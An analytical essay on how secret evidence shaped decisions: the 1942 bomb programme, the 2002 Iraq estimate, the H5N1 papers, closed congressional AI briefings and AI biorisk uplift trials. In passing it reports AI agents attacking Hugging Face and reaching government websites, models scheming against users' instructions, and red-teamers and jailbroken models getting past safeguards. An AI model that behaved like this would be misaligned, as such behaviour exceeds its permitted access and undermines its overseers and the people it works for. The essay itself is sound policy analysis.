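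Very few people were in a position to object. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that discussion of general policy was limited to himself, Conant, Wallace, the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, 1942). Wellerstein writes that all information on the subject reached Roosevelt through Bush, and that Roosevelt approved a sweeping programme apparently without consulting outside advisers. He thinks a more bureaucratic process could easily have delayed or stopped the project. That supports keeping the circle small if the evidence is sound. But if the British had been wrong about the physics and the Academy had missed it, such a small group would have had little chance of catching the mistake.

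When Vannevar Bush recommended a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in 1942, part of his case was a sincere but mistaken belief that Germany might be ahead. The belief had some basis, since Germany had set aside much of a Berlin institute for uranium research. But earlier that year, the German army had reviewed the question, judged a bomb technically feasible, and decided that it would take too long and cost too much to be worth a major effort. American physicists could check whether a bomb would work, but they had no comparable way to check what was happening in German laboratories.

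The public received no account of this until after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The secrecy was less effective against foreign governments. According to the Department of Energy, British discussions of the MAUD report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to the bomb programme.

### The Iraq estimate and its public version, 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program". They did so in a National Intelligence Estimate, which is supposed to be their most authoritative joint judgment on a subject. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2004) called this estimate the primary basis for Congress's authorisation of the war. Members of Congress were entitled to see the classified text. Everyone else had only an unclassified white paper, which the agencies published the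 same month.

The white paper differed from the estimate in more ways than leaving out the secrets. The agencies had begun work on it in May 2002, according to *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, a chapter of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2004 report on the failure. In the classified text, the analysts had written "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of several chemical agents. The public version dropped "We assess that", as an article archived by Global Policy Forum shows. It also left out the analysts' admission that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile.

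The committee found that, besides changing the hedges, the agencies omitted key dissenting opinions about Iraq's weapons capabilities from the white paper and overstated what they knew about its stockpiles, as the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported. In one place, the public version added threatening language that did not appear in the classified estimate. The committee concluded that by removing the caveats the agencies had "misrepresented their judgments to the public".

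Suppose a reader takes "we assess" to mean a 70% chance and a flat statement to mean 95%. If she would support a war only above 80%, deleting those two words changes her decision without giving her any new evidence. She can't detect the deletion by reading the public text closely, because a missing caveat, unlike a redaction, leaves no black bar. If she is like the people in the experiments on secrecy, knowing that the paper drew on classified material may also have made her trust it more.

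Secrecy does not explain most of these edits. The words "we assess" reveal no source or method, so the agencies could have kept them without harming security. There was at least an argument for cutting the line admitting a lack of information about the stockpile, because it might have told Baghdad something useful about the limits of American spying.

A senator who read the classified version would have found the caveats and the dissents, but the main conclusions would still have been wrong. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) notes the Senate committee's finding that the estimate's key judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The agencies had also failed to explain adequately to policymakers how uncertain those judgments were. To find this out for herself, the senator would have needed the raw reports behind the estimate and the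 time to compare them with it, work the committee did after the war had started.

Politicians then went further in their speeches than the agencies had in their documents. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reported that the committee, in a later report, found several of the administration's claims had no support in the intelligence available at the time, so some of the inaccuracies did not come from the agencies' judgments. The Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims* reported that the committee criticised White House officials for ignoring disagreements and uncertainties, but did not reach a clear verdict on whether they had misused the intelligence. The claims had therefore become more certain at three points: when analysts turned raw reports into an estimate, when the agencies turned the estimate into a white paper, and when officials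 spoke in public.

The best-known of those speeches was Secretary of State Colin Powell's presentation to the United Nations in February 2003. Secrecy rules slowed its correction as well as the original check. The National Security Archive noted that when the Senate committee published its first report in July 2004, the CIA was still reviewing the pages on the speech for declassification. The committee had withheld those pages from the agency until the day of release to prevent leaks or spin.

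Why the agencies became so certain remains in dispute. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no political pressure on analysts. The Carnegie Endowment objected that the content of intelligence reporting had shifted dramatically during 2002. Its report *Intelligence Failures* (2004), which compares the American assessments with the findings of UN weapons inspectors, is more careful and treats the shift as suggestive rather than as proof. The think tank also said that the failure had been evident from open sources "for many months". It said so more than a year after the invasion, when it was clear that the weapons had not turned up, so this does not show that an outsider could have proved the estimate wrong before the vote. In 2006 the committee completed the official check with *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism*, which compares the prewar assessments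 with what investigators learned in Iraq.

### The bird flu papers, 2011–12

In the bird flu dispute, officials had to decide whether to withhold the evidence at all. Two teams with American funding, one under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other under Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Both teams wanted to publish, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed their manuscripts before publication.

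CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that in December 2011 the NSABB, a US advisory board, recommended withholding key details of H5N1 research because it feared someone could use them to create and release a dangerous virus. Only selected scientists would get the full papers, and the public would get redacted versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

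Cohen (2012) reported in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* that Fouchier and Anthony Fauci, a senior official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), urged people at a meeting in Washington in early 2012 to rethink how dangerous the engineered viruses were. Both men knew the research far better than most of their audience, but they were not neutral, since Fouchier wanted to publish his work and the NIH had funded it. Outsiders did not have the full manuscript to check their claims against.

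The board met again on 29 and 30 March. This time its members had revised manuscripts, non-public epidemiological data, and security information from a classified briefing (NSABB, 2012). They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further clarifications. Collins (2012) reported the outcome in April in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the advice. Both papers appeared that year.

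The board said that the manuscripts still raised concerns about misuse but that additional information had changed its "risk-benefit calculation", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Outsiders could not tell which information had changed it. Between the two votes, the researchers had revised their papers, flu experts had offered new views, and the board had received unpublished data and a classified briefing. The day before the board announced its reversal, the government had also announced a new policy for overseeing risky research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, which may have reassured some members. If the classified briefing was decisive, the public cannot judge whether it should have been.

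The same members, given the same briefing over the same two days, agreed unanimously on Kawaoka's paper but split twelve to six on Fouchier's. The briefing alone cannot explain the difference, so something about the papers themselves must have mattered. The six who voted against publication had seen the same evidence as the other twelve. Their votes are a reason to doubt officials' claims that sceptics would agree if they could see the secret evidence.

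Later events have not settled who was right. Nobody appears to have used the papers to make a weapon, but that is weak evidence for the majority. Suppose the members who favoured publication put the chance of misuse within ten years at 0.1% and the opponents at 5%. A decade without misuse has a probability of 99.9% under the first estimate and 95% under the second, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05.

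### What separated the cases

In the bomb case, the Academy's members could test the claim with published science and their own calculations, because physics is the same everywhere. Experts in Washington could not determine whether Iraq had a chemical stockpile unless someone went to look, and a hostile government controlled the country. The bird flu board could examine the virology as well as anyone, but the dispute was about what unknown people might do with it and how much risk to accept for the sake of science.

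Claims about AI include all of these kinds. A second team can test whether a model can find a certain class of software flaw, much as the Academy tested the British claim, but the team needs access to the model and not just a library. Whether a foreign government plans to use such a model in an attack is more like the question about Iraq. Whether publishing a test result would help attackers is close to the question that divided the biosecurity board. An official who receives all three claims in one briefing could reasonably believe the first and doubt the others, even if the same person presents them with equal confidence.

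The sender's interests are a less reliable guide. The British scientists wanted the United States to commit its industry to building a bomb, and their errors about cost, date and fuel all made the project look easier than it was. The bias was real, but an official who dismissed the report because of it would have been wrong about the bomb. The Academy's review was valuable because it separated the claim that survived checking from the figures that needed correcting.

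The decisions also differed in how easy they were to reverse. Roosevelt's first step in October 1941 cost little, and he could have stopped there if the Academy had found a mistake. The biosecurity board also began with the reversible choice, since a journal can later publish a redacted paper in full but cannot take back a paper that people have read. An invasion cannot be reversed, yet Congress authorised the use of force in Iraq in October 2002, the same month the agencies completed the estimate. That left almost no time for anyone outside the agencies to compare the estimate's conclusions with the underlying reports.

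## Closed briefings and live demonstrations for lawmakers

Members of Congress usually encounter withheld evidence about AI in briefings closed to the public and the press. Only some of these briefings are classified. Since 2023, their topics have ranged from foreign armies' use of AI to an OpenAI system that attacked another company. Someone who hears only that Congress "has been briefed on AI" therefore knows very little about what evidence its members saw.

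### Who gets in and what they can repeat

Whoever convenes a closed briefing largely decides who attends. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced three "Senators-only" AI briefings (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*). This excluded the aides many senators rely on for technical advice. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee but not its members.

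Members and aides of that committee attended a closed briefing by Anthropic in May 2026. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, several of the most relevant members missed it, including Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat; Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee; and Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's top Democrat. Ramirez's office said that staff would give her a rundown, which leaves a lawmaker with an aide's summary of a company's presentation. If the session had been classified, only an aide with a clearance could have given her that summary.

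Reporters mostly hear attendees' impressions of closed briefings, whether the session was classified or merely private. People who attend a classified session may not pass on its classified contents, but they can say how alarmed they were, and they often do. What gets out of a private, unclassified session depends on the host's terms and the guests' discretion. An aide who described Anthropic's briefing to the press would do so only anonymously.

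A lawmaker can use secret material to decide how to vote or what to ask, but she cannot quote it in a bill or an open hearing. To persuade colleagues who were not in the room, she has to rebuild the case from public sources, and the best witnesses may not be available. Ogles's subcommittee scheduled an open hearing for 10 December 2026 on frontier AI and encryption, the subject of the NSA's warning that month. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses, from two security companies, an industry coalition and a research institute. None represents the NSA or a frontier model developer, the organizations that hold the evidence behind the warning.

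### The American sessions, 2023 to 2026

The first classified AI briefing for the whole Senate took place on 11 July 2023. Schumer and three colleagues had planned three sessions. Axios' *Senators to hold AI briefings* (2023) lists their topics as where AI is today, how the United States keeps its lead, and how its military and its adversaries are using AI. Only the last was classified. In a letter published by Senate Democrats (2023), Schumer told senators they would learn how the country was using AI to protect itself and what its adversaries were doing, but he did not mention tests of developers' models.

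The speakers included Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, according to the Congressional Record (2023). Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says* also lists the head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery and the White House science adviser, and reports that about 70 senators attended. Mike Rounds, a Republican who helped organise the session, counted 59, and outsiders cannot confirm even the attendance.

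Senators left the briefing with quite different impressions. Fox News (2023) reported that Schumer called it "eye-opening" and that Eric Schmitt said that from a military perspective the matter was "very existential because China's playing for keeps". Joni Ernst felt good about the country's position. Tim Kaine said he "didn't walk out more concerned" but understood in more detail what each side could do.

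A remark by Rounds may help explain the difference. He said the session "woke up" members who did not specialise in the subject to how deeply AI was already embedded in American defences. A senator's alarm may therefore reflect how little he knew beforehand as much as how strong the evidence was. A member who already thinks a threat likely is unlikely to be shocked by evidence of it, so her calm after a briefing is weak evidence that it contained nothing serious.

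That autumn Schumer began a series of nine AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from technology executives, academics, and representatives of labour and civil rights groups. The forums were closed to the public and the press, though they were not classified. Some participants' written statements are public, including one on biological weapons that contains far more detail than anything senators said after the July briefing.

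By April 2026, developers were briefing Congress about their own models. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, OpenAI said it had briefed other committees and the White House that week, besides its classified session for House Homeland Security staff, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff. Both companies were then working to give federal agencies access to the models they were warning the government about.

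The same month, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. Because reporters could follow it, AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) attributes questions to named members, including Eli Crane, who asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Voters can read about Crane's concern, but all they have from the classified staff sessions is an aide's list of topics.

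On 16 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing focused on loss of control of AI. Curi (2026) named three speakers in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

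Hinton said lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Afterwards he told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down. He evidently did not need a closed briefing to make that argument, and no secret document could have confirmed his estimate, because it was a forecast.

Choosing speakers with no stake in the companies reduced one kind of bias, but outside experts can present only what they have been able to find out. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI, which had already acknowledged an attempt on an Australian government site, disclosed that its agents had also reached the websites of three US federal agencies, according to AFP's *Trump To Host OpenAI, Google, Meta Chiefs At White House*.

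Two days before Sanders's session, Schumer asked the administration for a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted officials to explain the unpublished framework for testing frontier models, the controls that keep advanced chips from China, and their plans to defend hospitals, power grids and other services against AI-enabled attacks. His statement included no date or speakers for the briefing, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), and there seems to be no public report that it took place.

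In November Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, postponed a classified briefing that might have been more relevant to misalignment than any of these. The agenda included Anthropic's Mythos and "federal government awareness of non-public loss-of-control events (Hugging Face incident)", according to an email quoted in Brugger's *Classified briefing set to include embattled Commerce official is postponed*. The quoted part of the email doesn't make clear whether the government knows of undisclosed incidents or whether officials would only add private details about one that was already public.

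### What a demonstration proves

Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes a demonstration at the White House by Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector. He brought a black box, slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, that held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly. An AI chatbot had given him the recipe. It is not clear what officials decided as a result.

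The box was evidence that a chatbot could produce such a recipe and that Casagrande could get the ingredients. But the tubes would have looked the same if the chatbot had got a crucial step wrong, so officials had to take his word that it hadn't. His expertise made him credible, but it also made the box weak evidence of what a novice could do, because an expert knows which of a chatbot's answers to ignore.

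Casagrande (2023) gave a much fuller account in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, submitted to one of Schumer's forums that December. His company, Gryphon Scientific, had put several dozen questions about biological weapons to leading models, asking each question at least ten times because the answers vary. He reported that the models often made mistakes or invented things, but answered almost every question correctly at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

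Lawmakers who see a model give one correct answer cannot tell whether it is right 20% or 90% of the time, and the level of danger could be very different. Suppose an attack needs five correct answers, and a novice who cannot recognise a wrong answer accepts the first one each time. The novice gets all five right about once in 3,000 tries with the 20% model, and 59% of the time with the 90% model. An expert who can recognise the right answer and asks the 20% model each question ten times gets all five 57% of the time. These figures treat the answers as independent, which is generous, since a model may repeat the same mistake.

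A demonstration also doesn't show how well people would do without the model. Suppose novices succeed at some dangerous task 12% of the time with a model. The model adds little if they succeed 10% of the time with only the internet, but a lot if they succeed 1% of the time. Its output may look equally frightening in both cases.

Casagrande's statement described one attempt at such a comparison, which his team ran with the RAND Corporation. Groups with similar training planned a biological attack on paper, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better on the operational parts of the plan, but not on the scientific parts. The study had so few groups that it could easily have missed a real difference, and Casagrande expected better models within a year. He acknowledged that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison. The box of tubes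 dealt only with the science, so anyone who had seen nothing else might have expected a different result. The study used 2023 models, so its findings don't show what current ones can do.

In April 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a demonstration on shootings and bombings that used jailbroken models, which are models with their safeguards bypassed. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters that what he had seen "with just a short amount of time typing in questions, is very scary". Ogles was struck by how much of it was "readily off the shelf".

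Both remarks address who could do this, which most demonstrations don't. If the tools are already easy to get, a determined amateur could get them too. But the presenters had chosen models that were already jailbroken, and the committee would have needed a bomb technician to judge whether the answers were accurate, or any better than what a library offers. The remark about availability also affects which remedies would help, since testing unreleased frontier models would do nothing about jailbroken ones that people can already download.

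Anthropic's closed briefing on 13 May 2026 included a live demonstration of Mythos, a model the company was keeping from general release. An aide said in GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) that members could watch it find and reason through software vulnerabilities, and that this was one of the first live demonstrations to Congress. A software flaw is easier to verify than a recipe for a pathogen, because an expert can run the attack on an isolated computer and see whether it works. Members still could not tell whether Anthropic had picked an easy target, how many false leads the model usually produces, or whether a skilled person with ordinary tools would have found the same flaw the same day.

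Lawmakers could also watch the demonstration without concluding that the model was dangerous. The aide said it "reinforced the urgency" of getting the best American models to federal cyber defenders. According to a second person, members asked about keeping ahead of China in computing power and about the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* argues that company-sponsored briefings fill a vacuum in technical knowledge and "inevitably deliver messages aligned with company interests". The company's interest is hard to identify here, since a frightening demonstration could bring it both government customers and stricter rules.

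Lawmakers cannot easily reproduce a demonstration on their own. According to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026), Senate staff may use three ordinary chat tools, but the chamber's security office has not approved agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which carry out tasks by themselves. The office reasonably wants to protect Senate data, but a senator may therefore be comparing a developer's best demonstration with a chatbot her office uses to draft letters.

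Lawmakers would learn much more from a demonstration if they brought their own task, so that the presenter could not select one that works, and asked to see it attempted several times, including the failures. It would also help to have someone with a search engine attempt the same task separately, for comparison. For anything involving pathogens or weapons, an independent specialist with the right clearance would have to judge the answers, and lawmakers would then be relying more on the specialist than on what they had watched.

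### What officials did afterwards

Congress adjourned before the November 2026 midterm elections without passing a law to regulate AI (Common Dreams, *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested*). Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, and it was unclear whether members could even introduce a bill before the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Officials took smaller steps after several of the sessions, most of which they might well have taken anyway.

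| Session | What officials did next | How far the session explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Classified Senate briefing, July 2023 | Schumer opened his forums that autumn | He had announced them the month before the briefing |
| Insight Forums, from autumn 2023 | A bipartisan Senate group published a policy roadmap | Schumer had set up the forums to help develop legislation |
| Classified sessions for House staff, April 2026 | Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a national AI framework the following week | He can hardly have drafted it in a week |
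| Jailbroken models, April 2026 | Pfluger called for guardrails | Members said the session had given them new urgency |
| Mythos demonstration, May 2026 | Ogles planned a hearing; committee Democrats sought a classified briefing | Ogles had missed the demonstration |
| Sanders briefing, September 2026 | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed that month to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development | Sanders was already planning a bill before the briefing |

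A better test would compare the later votes and bills of members who attended a session with those of similar members who did not. It would be imperfect, because members who attend are probably more worried to begin with. Outside researchers cannot run this test without attendance lists.

### Private briefings that use public evidence

Staff at ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), meet lawmakers in private but use evidence that anyone can read. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) described her meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025.

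She began by showing parliamentarians a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, along with the list of scientists and company heads who had signed it. She also used newspaper articles, opinion polls and a published experiment in which models schemed against their users' instructions. When parliamentarians suspected the companies of hype, she replied with what signalling theory calls costly signals: Hinton had quit Google to speak out, and some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity.

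In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) reported 140 introductory briefings and over 100 supporters by February 2026 for the campaign, whose statement mentions extinction and calls for binding regulation. One in three of the people she met publicly backed it. ControlAI says it has also briefed over 100 members of Congress and their staff.

All of this is an advocate's report on her own work. People who accept a meeting about AI risk are not a random sample of Parliament, and signing a statement is a smaller commitment than voting for a law. The later totals don't give a success rate, since some supporters came through colleagues or constituents' emails. García Martínez also named other causes, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports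 that supporters of the campaign later co-sponsored an amendment in the House of Commons that would create statutory powers over catastrophic AI risk, but the House had not yet considered it when that assessment appeared.

Even with those caveats, her account shows that some lawmakers will commit themselves without seeing anything secret. It does not show that public evidence works better, because ControlAI asked each parliamentarian for one specific action, and there is no sign that the American sessions ended with such a request. One parliamentarian interrupted her to say that he could "go home very aware and still not know what to do", a problem a senator could also have after a classified briefing.

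García Martínez also advised, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." She meant that advocates should be consistent with different parties, but lawmakers can't repeat classified evidence either, because it is meant to stay secret. She found that politicians want to be able to explain an issue in their own words before they take a position. A lawmaker who has seen a secret report can tell her constituents only that they would be worried too if they had seen it.

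### The argument over closed doors

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which promotes public participation in AI policy, wrote to Schumer in June 2023 to ask for public hearings and the release of the briefing materials. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that he made a serious mistake by holding closed hearings instead. They complain that he gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators, that outsiders could not assess the executives' claims, and that the Senate never released a comprehensive record. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data then failed despite bipartisan support. Hickok and Rotenberg argue that the closed hearings contributed, because neither the press nor the public understood why the bills were needed.

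Their complaint about the record is mostly right. Casagrande's written statement survives, and the news site Tech Policy Press compiled an independent account of the forums, but the statement does not show what senators asked or whether another speaker contradicted it.

The claim that secrecy helped to kill the bills is harder to support. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Congress has also held many open hearings on AI, and those haven't produced a safety law either. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI still rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew figures that Hickok and Rotenberg cite. So a lack of public worry does not seem to have been the main obstacle by then, although people who worry about AI in general don't necessarily support a particular bill.

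Secrecy has some clear uses. Publicly showing a committee a working attack on unpatched software, or a model's answers about pathogens, would help potential attackers. Intelligence agencies will not discuss a foreign military's plans if doing so exposes their sources. Companies may also share more when rivals cannot listen in. The British parliamentarians who met ControlAI valued a setting where they could ask "silly questions", and a senator who does not know what a model is may also prefer to ask in private. That last reason justifies a private conversation but not secret evidence, and ControlAI used no secret evidence in its private meetings.

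These reasons apply to particular details and exchanges, and rarely to a whole session. Hickok and Rotenberg point out that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings and kept an open record even though its subject was national security. Senators asked for a similar division in August 2026, in a letter about how the administration decides to restrict access to advanced models. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office, requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, put 16 questions to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and wrote that Americans "deserve to know the details".

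The equivalent for a closed briefing would be to publish the date, the speakers, the attendance, members' questions, and the number of times any demonstration failed in rehearsal. Little of this would help an attacker, and it would let outsiders see whether members heard from anyone who disagreed with the presenter, which is currently very difficult to establish for any of the classified sessions.

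Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, so their Senate leader will have a large say in how the new Congress examines AI. Democratic senators re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his opponent, Chris Van Hollen, had backed a joint committee on AI, while Schumer had not said whether he supported one.

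## Developers' warnings and the demand for public specifics

Developers also issue public warnings while withholding the supporting evidence. Three of these warnings led to long disputes with sceptics over whether chatbots help novices make biological weapons, how much of a spying operation an AI system carried out by itself, and how good an unreleased model was at breaking into software.

### Biology: the study behind the Senate testimony

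In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help far more people carry out large biological attacks. According to *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), his company and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying the steps in weapon-making that require knowledge nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. Models could already fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei forecast a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two or three years unless developers added safeguards.

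He described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted more. He added that the officials and research institutes the company had briefed all "found our results disquieting". Their reaction added little evidence, because they had all heard the same company's account of the same study. Even so, senators from both parties were alarmed, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

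Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, a blog post from the same month, gave slightly more detail. The experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning a model without the monitoring the company uses on its public versions, and had learned to get past its safeguards. They found that it sometimes gave expert-level answers. That November, the company declined to say more about the results, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023).

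The anonymous blogger 1a3orn examined this evidence in *Propaganda or Science*. The blogger argued that anyone who wants to restrict AI models because of bioweapons must show that the models provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. The blogger asked whether the experts had also spent 150 hours searching the internet for the same material. Without that comparison, even Anthropic could not know how much its model had added.

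The post's argument about obstacles is less convincing. It suggested that if knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove only 0.1% of it. But making a weapon requires several steps, and a person must succeed at all of them. Suppose nine in ten people would fail for lack of knowledge, and 999 in 1,000 of the rest would fail at the laboratory work. One person in 10,000 would succeed. Perfect advice would raise that to one in 1,000, a tenfold increase, even though the laboratory work is by far the harder obstacle. But if most people can already find the knowledge online, the model adds almost nothing, so the comparison with the internet is the more important of the two demands.

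Some readers replied that biosecurity researchers cannot publish their best evidence. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote that people in the field base their views partly on information they cannot safely share. The commenter admitted that someone who misread a secret example would still be wrong. The blogger answered that an organisation seeking laws on the basis of secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach", and should pay trusted people who disagree with it to work on the problem together.

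Most of the information the critics asked for would not have helped an attacker. Nobody could learn how to make a pathogen from a comparison group's average score or the number of hours its members spent on Google. If Anthropic had run the comparison, it could have published both figures and still kept every dangerous answer secret.

### What the trials found

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), researchers at the American think tank RAND, ran that comparison in *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks*, published in January 2024. They had teams plan a biological attack on paper. Walsh (2024) describes 15 teams of three, all with internet access. For each of four scenarios, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. The plans made with AI were not significantly more viable than those made without it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold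 Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, give the p-value as 0.64. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

In discussing the limits of such research, Walsh quoted the study's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack. A null result from 15 teams cannot support a claim that strong. The chatbots also dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported a similar comparison using GPT-4. Access to the model raised accuracy scores on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

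In 2025, Anthropic published contrary results from its own controlled trials. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported much higher scores and far fewer critical failures among people using Claude Opus 4. *How to solve AI biosecurity* puts the improvement at 2.53 times.

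Anthropic responded by adding stricter safeguards to Opus 4, which it called a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. It did not claim that such people could now make a weapon. As The Stack's *Claude 4* noted, the company's safety report said that the models made errors that "would have prevented real-world success for many actors". Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that developers' tests were not strong evidence that amateurs could build such weapons, but that Anthropic's precautions were largely justified. Both judgments can be right, since a safeguard that imposes a fairly small burden is worth adding at a much lower probability of harm than a ban would be.

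All of these trials measured plans, and a person with a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. Semafor quoted Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes, on the importance of tacit knowledge. This is hands-on skill that people learn in the laboratory and find hard to write down. In 2024 Anthropic had tested hands-on laboratory work with only eight people and saw no benefit from AI. The participants without AI did surprisingly well, though the tasks were basic. The company then helped pay for a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

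That appears to be the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, since the same two organisations funded it. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

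Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success anywhere from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely.

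The trial was less informative than its size suggests because hardly anyone completed the core tasks. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to do so. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the odds of success and that it makes no difference. A briefer then tells her only that there was "no significant difference". That result had a 64% probability if AI doubles the odds and about 95% if it makes no difference, so her estimate that AI doubles the odds should fall from 50% to about 40%. If she also learns that the successes split four to five, she can calculate the probability of that split under each hypothesis, and her estimate should fall to about 30%. Publishing those two numbers would therefore double the drop in her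 estimate, from about 10 percentage points to about 20, without helping anyone make a virus.

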